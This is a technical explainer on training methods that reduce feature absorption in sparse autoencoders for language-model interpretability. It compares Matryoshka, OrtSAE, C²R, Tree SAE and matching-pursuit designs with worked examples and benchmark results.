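Each training step of a Matryoshka SAE works like this:

1. Keep the latents in a fixed order, with several cutoffs. For a dictionary of 65,536 latents, Bussmann and colleagues used cutoffs of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.
2. Encode the activation once, with the usual limit on how many latents may fire.
3. Reconstruct the activation from the first 2,048 latents alone, then from the first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary.
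4. Add up the five reconstruction errors and train on the total.

The latents up to a given cutoff form a prefix. If $E_m$ is the squared error of the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the loss with these cutoffs is

$$\mathcal{L} = E_{2048} + E_{6144} + E_{14336} + E_{30720} + E_{65536} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The last term revives latents that have stopped firing. Versions with an L1 penalty also add that penalty for each prefix.

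Each of the first 2,048 latents contributes to all five reconstructions, while each of the last 34,816 contributes only to the largest. General latents, which help on many inputs, therefore tend to come early in the order. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in SAEs that Google DeepMind trained with a Matryoshka loss on its Gemma 3 models. Early latents fired much more often than late ones, though the order did not strictly follow frequency.

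### Why a silent parent now raises the loss

Take the two-latent code from the proof, and let the first prefix contain only the main latent and the second contain both latents. On the word "short", the two codes compare as follows:

| | Ideal code | Absorbed code |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, main latent alone | 1 | 2 |
| Squared error, both latents | 0 | 0 |
| Activation, main latent alone | 1 | 0 |
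| Total activation, both latents | 2 | 1 |

The main latent can't reconstruct "short", so its error is 1 even when it fires. If it doesn't fire, the first letter is missing too and the error doubles. "Short" makes up 5 percent of inputs in the worked example, so absorption adds 0.05 to the expected error. It also lowers the expected L1 term by 0.05 in each prefix, which reduces the loss by $0.1\lambda$ in total. The fully absorbed code has a lower loss than the ideal one only if $\lambda$ is above 0.5, whereas in an ordinary SAE any positive $\lambda$ is enough.

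A little partial absorption still lowers the loss. Along the path in the proof, the best $\delta$ now equals $\lambda$, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the main latent fires at 0.9 on "short" instead of 0.

Under a TopK limit, absorption frees a slot for another active latent instead of reducing a sparsity penalty. In the earlier example with $k = 2$, silencing the parent latent made room for "follows a comma" and reduced the error by 1. Suppose the parent latent is in the first of five prefixes and the other two latents are in the last group. Silencing the parent still reduces the error of the full reconstruction by 1, but it adds 1 to the error of each of the four smaller reconstructions.

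This protection depends on the parent latent being in an earlier group than the child, which the loss does not guarantee. Zhang and colleagues treat this ordering as an extra assumption in their analysis of Matryoshka SAEs. If parent and child are both among the last 34,816 latents, they contribute only to the full reconstruction, and the usual incentive for absorption applies. That group is more than half of the dictionary, so the method mainly protects concepts general enough to be learned in an earlier group.

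Zhang and colleagues also predict that training will drop the children at a lower $\lambda$ once a prefix has fixed the parent in place. Each active child then needs a further latent, which adds $\lambda$ to the loss and removes an error of $\alpha^2$, the size of the child's distinguishing part. Training therefore drops the children when $\lambda$ exceeds $\alpha^2$, instead of $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of active children. With $k = 3$ and $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the threshold falls from 0.375 to 0.25. The argument is heuristic, but their synthetic tests did show the shift.

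### A toy tree and the word "Lily"

Bussmann and colleagues first tried the method on a tree of artificial features in 20 dimensions, using SAEs with 20 latents. The ordinary SAE absorbed the parent features into the child latents, while in the Matryoshka SAE, parent latents kept firing whichever child was present, and the decoder columns matched the true features with only slight overlap. The setting was favorable because training adjusted the sparsity penalty to reach the true average number of active features, 1.23, whereas the corresponding number for a language model is unknown.

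They found a natural example in a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. They trained ordinary SAEs of several widths and followed one concept from each to the next:

| SAE | Latent for female words | "Lily" and "Sue" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 300 latents | Fires on "she", "her", "girl" and female names | The general latent fires |
| Ordinary, 1,000 latents | Still fires on most female words | Separate latents fire and the general latent doesn't |
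| Matryoshka, 25,000 latents | Fires on female words without these gaps | Separate latents fire along with the general latent |

Someone who looked only at the 1,000-latent SAE could conclude that the model doesn't treat "Lily" as a female name. The Matryoshka SAE is 25 times as wide at the same average sparsity, so it had more room for specific latents that could absorb the concept. But this is a single example, chosen to illustrate the problem, with no measurement of recall.

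### Results on Gemma 2 2B

The main test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on 500 million tokens and compared them with six other designs from SAEBench, keeping the data and its order the same. These are the results for 65,536 latents at an L0 of 40:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption score | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
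| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Training time | About 50% longer | Baseline |

The absorption figures are SAEBench scores, so 0.49 doesn't mean that BatchTopK latents failed to fire on 49 percent of words. Still, flaws in the score are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. The two SAEs have the same width and L0, so accidental overlap with the probe should affect both about equally. The BatchTopK SAE also has more main latents per letter, which should lower its absorption score.

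The theory predicts this small loss in reconstruction, because absorption uses a limited number of latents efficiently. When Bussmann and colleagues inserted each SAE's reconstructions into the model, its next-token predictions were about as good with either SAE at higher L0 values. At low L0, they were somewhat worse with the Matryoshka SAE.

Another test, which needed no labels, trained a second SAE on the decoder columns of the first. Absorption and composite latents both leave shared directions in many of these columns, so the second SAE can compress them well. It explained 55 percent of the variance in a BatchTopK SAE's decoder but only 42 percent in a Matryoshka SAE's, at a width of 36,864. This agrees with the first-letter result and doesn't depend on spelling.

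Bussmann and colleagues tested sparse probing by picking the best single latent for each of 35 classification tasks, covering professions, sentiment, language, code and news. Matryoshka latents beat BatchTopK latents at every L0 and beat all the other designs when L0 was low. The Matryoshka SAEs also led on both of SAEBench's concept removal tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. The lead on spurious correlation removal is weaker evidence than it looks, because that test did poorly in Chanin's audit.

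The benefit doesn't appear everywhere. On a model trained to play chess, where researchers know the board state, Matryoshka SAEs represented it no better than other designs, and slightly worse at an L0 above about 150. Bussmann and colleagues point out that the model has only 512 dimensions, so such an L0 is a large share of its capacity. On GPT-2 small, Dalili and Mahdavi's Matryoshka SAE had a worse first-letter score than their TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. The improvement on Gemma may therefore depend on the model or on choices such as the cutoffs.

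Bussmann and colleagues varied those choices in shorter training runs:

| Change | Absorption | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Weight each error by the number of latents its group adds | Worse | Better next-token predictions, worse spurious correlation removal |
| Three prefixes instead of five | Worse | Better next-token predictions, worse spurious correlation removal |
| Ten prefixes instead of five | Slightly better | Much worse next-token predictions, latents harder to interpret |
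| Stop larger reconstructions from influencing earlier latents | Better at low L0 | Worse predictions, sparse probing and spurious correlation removal |

Stronger pressure on the early latents reduces absorption further but makes the SAE worse in other ways. Sparse probing did not improve as absorption fell, which suggests that absorption is not the only problem with these latents.

### Feature hedging

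*Feature Hedging*, by Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, offers an explanation: a small prefix is in effect a narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs mix features together.

They demonstrate this with an SAE that has only one latent. The data contains orthogonal parent and child features that occur at the same frequencies as in the hierarchical toy model, where an SAE with one latent per feature learned the absorbed code. Ideally, the single latent would track only the parent, but the trained latent also includes some of the child. Its cosine similarity with the child is about a quarter of its similarity with the parent.

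A short calculation gives nearly the same number. If one latent of length 1 has to minimise the squared error on this data, the best direction contains 0.24 times as much of the child as of the parent:

| Features present | Share of inputs | Error, pure parent latent | Error, mixed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 20% | 0 | 0.05 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 1 | 0.55 |
| Average over all inputs | | 0.050 | 0.038 |

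The mixed latent is slightly wrong on most words that start with S, but it recovers almost half of what the pure latent misses on "short". Squared error penalises one large mistake more than several small ones, so the mixture has the lower loss.

A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help here. The child never appears without the parent, so mixing it into the latent doesn't make the latent fire on more inputs. But if the child also appears on 10 percent of the inputs without the parent, a mixed latent fires on some of those too. In that case, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that raising the L1 coefficient from 0.001 to 0.1 removed the hedging. If the two features are negatively correlated, the latent picks up a negative amount of the second one, and a stronger penalty has no effect.

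Hedging and absorption can affect the same pair of features, but they differ in most other ways:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |
| Latents available | One for each feature | One for only one of the features |
| Relation between the features | Hierarchy | Any correlation, positive or negative |
| Parent latent's encoder | Gains a negative part of the child | Gains a positive part of the child |
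| Parent latent's decoder | Stays clean | Gains a positive part of the child |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |

The encoder and decoder rows describe a parent and child in a hierarchy. When a latent is used as a detector, hedging is more likely than absorption to lower precision, because a latent that includes part of a correlated feature can fire when only that feature is present.

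#### Hedging in language models

Hedging should shrink when the missing feature gets its own latent, so Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso looked for it in real SAEs by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. They also continued training a copy without the new latents, then measured how much further the old decoder columns had moved along the new latents' directions than along random directions. They used the decoder because, in the toy model, absorption changes only the parent's encoder.

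In one case, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents came to represent links to CSS style sheets in HTML. The old latent that lost the most of this direction represented the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use to link style sheets and other files. The "rel" latent looks like a parent that had been hedging with its most common child.

In SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far stronger in the narrow ones, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, though it occurred at every width. The smallest prefix Bussmann and colleagues used has 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging is strong.

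### Balancing the two failures

Because the two failures push the parent latent's encoder in opposite directions, the right mixture of them could cancel out. *Feature Hedging* proposes a "balance Matryoshka SAE" that gives each prefix its own weight $\beta_m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} + \sum_{m} \beta_m\,(E_m + \lambda S_m)$$

The sum runs over the cutoffs, $E_m$ is again the squared error with the first $m$ latents, and $S_m$ is the sparsity penalty on them. Setting every weight to 1 gives the standard Matryoshka loss, and setting all but the last to zero gives the loss of an ordinary SAE.

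A toy model shows how the weight on the inner loss affects absorption. A parent feature fires on 25 percent of inputs, and each of its three children fires on 15 percent of those. The SAE has four latents, with only the parent's in the inner prefix, and training starts from the correct solution. With an inner weight of 0, the parent latent's encoder gains negative components of the child features, as in absorption. When only the inner loss trains the parent latent, equivalent to an infinite weight, these components are positive. At a weight of 0.25, the two effects nearly cancel, and the SAE stays close to the true features.

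This also helps explain the variant in which Bussmann and colleagues stopped larger reconstructions from influencing earlier latents. That influence opposes hedging, so removing it could easily worsen probing even as absorption falls. *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a post accompanying a set of publicly released SAEs, gives this as the reason for keeping that influence.

For Gemma 2 2B, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso used prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. They gave the full dictionary a weight of 1 and multiplied the weight by a constant for each successively smaller prefix. A multiplier of 0.75 gives weights of about 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1, from smallest prefix to largest. They trained ten SAEs with different random seeds for every multiplier, which makes the comparison more reliable than single runs would.

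A multiplier of about 0.75 gave better results than the standard Matryoshka loss or an ordinary SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting and targeted probe perturbation, while still scoring well on absorption. However, scores on spurious correlation removal improved with higher multipliers. This test should measure much the same thing as targeted probe perturbation, and the researchers couldn't explain why their results differed.

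A single weight per prefix can't balance hedging and absorption for every parent-child pair. When the three children in the toy model fired on 2, 20 and 50 percent of the parent's inputs, the best single weight was about 0.17. The parent latent then hedged slightly with the most common child, while the rarest child absorbed it slightly. Real concepts have many children with very different frequencies, so a balanced SAE probably contains some hedging and some absorption. A separate weight for each latent might do better, but *Feature Hedging* leaves that to future work.

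A good average can also hide the remaining errors. Cancelling a positive component with a negative one makes the encoder look right, but both incentives remain, and the balance could shift on text where the child concepts have different frequencies.

### Reusing a core of general latents

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, by Martin-Linares and Ling, keeps the nested loss and changes where the general latents come from. Instead of learning them anew in every SAE, it selects a small core and reuses it. Starting from one of SAEBench's Matryoshka SAEs, each cycle has three steps:

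1. Score every latent in the smallest prefix by its effect on the model's next-token loss. The score multiplies the latent's activation by the gradient of the loss along its decoder direction, and uses the 99th percentile over many tokens.
2. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90 percent of the total score.
3. Train a new SAE that includes this set in every prefix. Copy only the encoder directions of the chosen latents, freeze them, and start everything else from scratch.

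After seven cycles on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents were in both of the last two cores. Martin-Linares and Ling then trained new SAEs around these directions at several sparsity levels. As a check, they also trained an SAE with a random core of the same size. That SAE almost stopped using its core, while the SAE with the selected core kept using it.

The new SAEs did better than the standard Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and on RAVEL, which tests whether changing one fact leaves others unchanged. But descriptions of their latents became much less accurate at the lowest L0 values.

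Two design choices could explain the lower absorption. The core latents are exempt from the limit on active latents, so silencing one doesn't make room for another. Their encoder directions are also fixed, so they can't develop new exceptions for particular children. SAEs whose core latents counted toward the limit showed similar overall trends, so the exemption isn't the whole explanation. But freezing an encoder would also preserve any exceptions it already had. The selection rule doesn't check for these, so it could select a latent that matters a great deal to the model's predictions but doesn't fire on "short".

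Finding the core takes seven extra training runs, but training an SAE around it then takes no more compute than usual. The published test covers one layer of one model. A core of 197 latents can protect only a few very general concepts.

### Dead latents and Gemma Scope 2

At low L0, Matryoshka SAEs also have many latents that almost never fire. In large-scale tests on artificial data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso traced part of the cause to the loss term that revives such latents. The usual version trains them to reconstruct whatever the full dictionary misses, but a latent in the first prefix has to help reduce the much larger error left by its own prefix. Computing the term separately for each prefix improved the SAEs and reduced the number of dead latents without eliminating them. No SAE design in the tests recovered all the features. They see the remaining problem as how to learn clean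 features when the dictionary has fewer latents than there are true features.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) adapts the nested loss for another purpose, separating slowly changing information from details of individual tokens. It trains the first half of a 32,768-latent dictionary to reconstruct the average activation over a turn of conversation, and the full dictionary to reconstruct each token. A parent and child that both describe the whole turn could still end up in the same half.

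The largest public use of Matryoshka training is Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* cites earlier evidence of reduced absorption when explaining the choice. However, McDougall and colleagues don't report absorption scores for the new SAEs, and they list as an open question whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting.

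L0 also matters when choosing among these SAEs. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), their model cards give target L0 ranges of roughly 10 to 20 for the small setting, 30 to 60 for medium and 60 to 150 for big. On Gemma 2, absorption was worst at low L0, so the small setting is probably the riskiest for finding a general detector, even with a Matryoshka loss.

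## Other changes to training that reduce absorption

Absorption requires an encoder that can keep the parent latent off on some inputs that contain its concept, a child latent whose decoder includes the parent's direction, and a gain in sparsity when the parent doesn't fire. Matryoshka training leaves all of this possible but raises the training loss when the parent doesn't fire. Other methods are designed to remove one of the three conditions, with mixed success.

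### Tying the encoder to the decoder

An SAE with tied weights uses the same direction to detect a feature and to reconstruct it. The fully absorbed code in the proof needs a main latent with encoder $f_1 - f_2$ and decoder $f_1$, so a tied SAE can't represent it.

Suppose a tied SAE with ReLU and no biases had one latent pointing along "starts with S" and another along the diagonal between "starts with S" and "short". On "short", the first latent would fire at 1 and the second at 1.41, and together they would add the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction twice. On "silver", the second latent would fire at 0.71 when it should be off. The SAE would have worse reconstruction and more total activation than with the ideal code, so training would not favor this arrangement.

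In Chanin and colleagues' four-feature toy model, tying the encoder and decoder weights removed the absorption, and the SAE recovered every feature. Tying also worked with ten features in nine dimensions, but the reconstruction error was no longer zero. Some error is expected, because only an encoder with separate weights can point away from overlapping features. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a mean cosine similarity of only 0.57 between encoder and decoder directions in an SAE for text embeddings. The similarity was lower for latents that resembled other latents, which suggests that SAE encoders do point away from overlapping features.

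Those toy models used an L1 penalty, and tying may protect much less against absorption under TopK. If only one of the same two tied latents can fire, the diagonal latent fires on "short", where its activation is 1.41 against 1, and reconstructs the word exactly. The other latent fires on "silver", where its activation is 1 against 0.71, and is also exact. This is full absorption with tied weights and no error. The encoder needs no exception for "short" because competition between the latents already silences the other latent there. The same competition kept main latents silent in the TopK SAEs that Zhang, Lin and colleagues examined.

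The evidence that tying weights reduces absorption still comes mostly from toy models. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tie the weights of the SAEs they use to measure superposition, partly to prevent absorption. They cite the earlier work for this and accept that reconstruction may suffer. There seems to be no published absorption score for a tied SAE on a language model. Chanin and colleagues also suggested, but didn't test, a penalty that keeps the encoder and decoder similar without making them identical.

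### Penalising similar decoder directions

In the fully absorbed toy code, the parent and child decoder columns have a cosine similarity of 0.71. In the ideal code it is 0. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, therefore add a penalty on similar columns to a BatchTopK SAE:

$$L_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\max_{j \ne i}\, \cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2$$

Here $m$ is the number of latents and $d_i$ is the decoder column of latent $i$. The penalty counts only the nearest neighbour of each latent. Comparing all 65,536 latents with one another at every step would be slow, so OrtSAE shuffles them into eight groups and looks for neighbours within each group. A given parent and child land in the same group about one time in eight. Even if OrtSAE applies the penalty only at every fifth step, it compares the two about 6,000 times in a run of 500 million tokens.

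On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 70, OrtSAE reduced absorption by 65 percent compared with BatchTopK, a drop of 0.17. Those two figures imply a fall from about 0.26 to 0.09, although an appendix that varies the number of groups gives 0.15 to 0.20 for OrtSAE at the same L0. The results for layer 20 of two models, also at an L0 of 70, are easier to pin down:

| SAE | Gemma 2 2B, absorption | Gemma 2 2B, variance explained | Llama 3 8B, absorption | Llama 3 8B, variance explained |
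|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.371 | 78.4% | 0.490 | 70.4% |
| BatchTopK | 0.220 | 84.3% | 0.148 | 76.9% |
| OrtSAE | 0.095 | 83.6% | 0.070 | 76.2% |
| Matryoshka | 0.015 | 81.1% | 0.022 | 72.2% |

OrtSAE removes roughly half of the absorption and lowers variance explained by less than one point. Matryoshka training removes most of the other half as well, but lowers variance explained by three to five points. OrtSAE takes only 4 to 11 percent longer to train than BatchTopK, depending on the number of groups.

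It isn't obvious why the penalty works as well as it does. The "short" latent had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe. In a space as large as Gemma's, a random latent's nearest neighbour would have a similarity of about 0.09, so the penalty can hardly separate this kind of absorption from chance overlap. It should have much more effect on latents like the one for "st", whose similarity with the probe was 0.48, because the penalty squares the similarity and so counts that overlap 16 times as much as the one for "short". If this is right, the absorption left in an OrtSAE may consist largely of cases like "short", where a small overlap matters because the latent fires so strongly, but nobody appears to have checked this.

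Korznikov and colleagues also find that a BatchTopK latent that fires only on "Queen" has a decoder direction close to a sum of the directions of two OrtSAE latents, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles. We would expect to see this in the decoder if the penalty undid absorption. But the comparison uses only directions, so we can't tell from it whether the royal-titles latent fires on the word "Queen".

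#### Charging for activity across the whole batch

The OrtSAE penalty is the same for a child that appears every hundred tokens and one that appears every million, while the saving from absorption grows with the child's frequency. Common children therefore have the most to gain from putting up with the penalty. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, make the penalty depend on activity as well. For each latent $i$ and its nearest neighbour $j$, their loss adds

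$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\|Z_i\|_2 + \|Z_j\|_2\big)$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two decoder columns (or zero if it is negative) and $Z_i$ lists latent $i$'s activations over a batch of inputs.

The norms reverse the preference that an L1 penalty creates. With the frequencies from the earlier worked example, where 20 percent of inputs contain the parent alone and 5 percent contain both features, the two codes compare like this:

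| Code | Average L1 cost | Sum of the two norms, divided by the square root of the batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.300 | 0.724 |
| Fully absorbed | 0.271 | 0.763 |

Because of the square root, the penalty on a latent's norm rises only slightly when a latent that already fires on 20 percent of inputs fires on another 5 percent, but strengthening the child latent from 1 to 1.41 raises its norm by the full 41 percent.

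However, the norms alone don't favor the ideal code, since their sum is lowest, at 0.707, when the child has absorbed a third of the parent. Jin and colleagues prove that the norms discourage absorption only above a certain amount, and found that 88 percent of 4,555 absorbed pairs in their SAEs were above it. In this example, the factor $\rho^2$ counters the remaining absorption, because it is zero when the columns are orthogonal.

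They trained each kind of SAE five times on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. The average absorption scores, with 95 percent confidence intervals, were 0.191 ± 0.024 for BatchTopK, 0.082 ± 0.020 for OrtSAE, 0.066 ± 0.019 for C²R and 0.036 ± 0.007 for Matryoshka. According to the paper's text, C²R did best here, but Matryoshka has the lowest score in the table, and the intervals for C²R and OrtSAE overlap. C²R did score lowest on Qwen3-8B, at 0.0018 compared with 0.0032 for Matryoshka. But BatchTopK scored only 0.0074 on that model, so there was little absorption to remove.

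C²R seems to reduce absorption with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. The model's output distribution stayed as close to the original as with BatchTopK, and slightly closer than with Matryoshka. Doubling the penalty reduced absorption from 0.059 to 0.043 but began to damage reconstruction. Applying it to every pair of latents, not just nearest neighbours, reduced absorption to 0.026 but damaged reconstruction considerably more.

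Both penalties are based on the assumption that similar directions are a sign of redundancy. But the model's own features sometimes overlap, as the months do in Mistral-7B. A penalty would then push latents away from the directions the model uses, a risk that Jin and colleagues acknowledge for C²R. An absorption score wouldn't show whether this had happened.

### Building the hierarchy into the SAE

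A more direct approach is to forbid the child latent from firing without its parent. Cao and colleagues do this in the Tree SAE, which arranges latents in layers and assigns each one a parent in an earlier layer (or the root, which is always on). If $f_c$ and $f_p$ are the ordinary activations of a child latent and its parent, the child's final activation is

$$f_c^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_c(x) & \text{if } f_p^*(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

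This is the activation condition. It rules out full absorption between an assigned pair, because silencing "starts with S" would silence "short" too.

Under this rule, the parent could still fire at only 0.01, just enough to allow the child to fire, while the child does all the reconstruction. The Tree SAE discourages this with a Matryoshka-style loss across its layers, which is higher when a parent barely fires. This loss also helps meet the reconstruction condition, which requires the parent's decoder direction to contribute to the child's concept.

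The Tree SAE also learns during training which child latents belong to which parents. Every few thousand steps, it moves child latents that have stopped firing to parents whose inputs still have a lot of unexplained error. Halfway through training, any latents that are still dead move to the root, where they can fire without depending on a parent latent.

The main tests used layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with about 24,600 latents and L0 values from 32 to 80. On first-letter absorption, Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs, and both did much better than TopK. (The paper gives these scores only in charts.) Tree SAEs also reconstructed activations better than either, so reducing absorption didn't make reconstruction less accurate here. The clearest gain was in the hierarchy, where far more Tree SAE pairs passed Cao and colleagues' check that both latents in a supposed parent-child pair pointed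 towards the child's concept.

They name dead latents as the main problem, even with the reassignment. The tree has two other drawbacks. Each latent has only one parent, but "short" is both an adjective and a word that starts with S, and neither of those concepts contains the other. If the tree puts "short" under "adjective", the "short" latent can still absorb "starts with S". Errors also pass down the tree. If a parent misses an input, none of its children can fire either, so a user who sees that a "Monday" latent didn't fire has to check whether the "weekday" latent above it failed.

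Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, give each general latent a small SAE of its own. The design follows evidence that language models represent "corgi" as the "dog" direction plus a second part that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. For each input:

1. The top level keeps its 32 strongest latents.
2. Each of those opens its own small SAE, which has 16 or 64 sublatents and works in just 4 or 8 dimensions.
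3. At most one sublatent fires in each small SAE, and it adds detail to what the general latent writes.

One general latent responds to marriage and has sublatents for engagements and divorces. Firing "dog" and "corgi" together takes up one of the 32 places, the same as firing "dog" alone, so silencing "dog" doesn't free a place. SASA's groups remove the incentive to silence the general latent in much the same way. Two top-level latents can still absorb from each other, so the protection depends on "corgi" becoming a sublatent of "dog".

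On layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, this SAE absorbed less than a TopK SAE, and its absorption grew more slowly with width. The scores again appear only in a chart. It also reconstructed activations considerably better, with little extra computation. But each of the 32 active latents can have an active sublatent, so up to 64 units may be active, compared with 32 in the TopK SAE. This difference could explain some of the improvement.

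### Choosing latents one at a time

An ordinary encoder computes all the latents at once. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replace it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks them in sequence:

1. Start with the whole activation vector as the remainder.
2. Find the latent whose decoder direction has the largest dot product with the remainder.
3. Write that latent at that strength, and subtract what it wrote.
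4. Repeat with the new remainder for a set number of steps.

After each subtraction, the remainder is orthogonal to the latent just chosen, so the next latent captures something the last one didn't, even if their directions overlap. This suits a hierarchy in which parent and child directions are orthogonal but sibling directions are similar.

On an artificial tree of 20 features (11 parents, three of which had three children each), ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parents into children. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but pushed siblings in opposite directions. Only the matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the levels and the similarity between siblings, though it did worse when siblings overlapped strongly.

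Cao and colleagues found the opposite on a language model, GPT-2 small, where the matching-pursuit SAE absorbed more than the TopK SAE. The matching-pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction of all the designs they tested, but its latents were the hardest to interpret.

The two-feature example suggests why. With the ideal dictionary, matching pursuit needs two steps to reconstruct "short". With the absorbed dictionary, it picks the diagonal latent first, because 1.41 is larger than 1, and nothing remains for "starts with S" to explain. "Silver" also takes one step. So the absorbed dictionary is better when steps are limited, as it is under TopK, and the orthogonal remainder keeps the parent from firing. The toy tree may have avoided this because its inputs contain so few features that the SAE had more steps than it needed.

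Costa and colleagues proposed the design to study features that a single linear step can't detect, not as a better general-purpose SAE, and most of their tests used vision models. Users can change the number of steps after training, and an extra step never increases the error. However, a direct implementation is slow because it searches the dictionary again for each active latent.

### The methods side by side

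Scores in the table are comparable only between rows with the same letter in the last column, which come from the same experiment.

| Method | What it changes | Model | Absorption measure | Result | Main cost | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied weights | The encoder can't make exceptions | Toy models with 4 and 10 features | Comparison with true features | No absorption | Higher error when features overlap | A |
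| OrtSAE | Similar decoder columns cost more | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | SAEBench first letters | 0.082, against 0.191 for BatchTopK | Slightly longer training, 4.6% dead latents | B |
| C²R | Similar columns cost more if active | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | SAEBench first letters | 0.066, against 0.191 | Slightly longer training, 0.9% dead latents | B |
| Matryoshka | A silent parent costs more | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | SAEBench first letters | 0.036, against 0.191 | Weaker reconstruction, hedging | B |
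| Tree SAE | A child can't fire without its parent | GPT-2 small, layer 5 | First letters | Better than TopK, similar to Matryoshka (chart only) | Dead latents, one parent each | C |
| Matching pursuit | Latents fire in sequence | GPT-2 small, layer 5 | First letters | Worse than TopK (chart only) | Slow encoding, latents harder to interpret | C |
| Muchane and colleagues | Children don't use up places | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | First letters, based on the probe direction | Better than TopK (chart only) | Up to twice as many active units | D |

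The same method on the same layer can score very differently in two papers. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK scored 0.220 at an L0 of 70 in the OrtSAE paper and 0.109 at an L0 of 100 in the C²R paper. The difference in L0 would account for some of the gap, and the two papers may also have used different settings for the metric.

### Whether to retrain

For one known concept with labelled examples, a probe is still the simpler choice, and none of this is necessary.

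A public dictionary is the sensible choice for exploring a model, finding candidate concepts or working with a few latents. The user can check those few latents for absorption and ignore it in the rest. If a Matryoshka version exists, as it does for Gemma 3, it is probably the better starting point for general concepts.

Retraining makes sense when a project, such as circuit tracing, depends on too many general latents to audit, or when no public dictionary covers the model or layer. It takes fairly little compute for a small model. Korznikov and colleagues report six to ten hours on one H100 GPU for a dictionary of 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. For a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, collecting the activations alone could take far more compute.

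For someone who does retrain, the best method depends on what the project most needs to preserve. Matryoshka training has the strongest evidence of reducing absorption. OrtSAE and C²R are better suited to work that replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, because reconstruction errors then change the model's behavior. The Tree SAE is worth trying when the hierarchy is what is being studied, though most of its evidence comes from GPT-2 small.

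In each case, an ordinary BatchTopK SAE trained on the same data is a useful baseline, with at least three seeds for both. The test should include concepts from the project as well as first letters, since SAEs can rank differently on the two.
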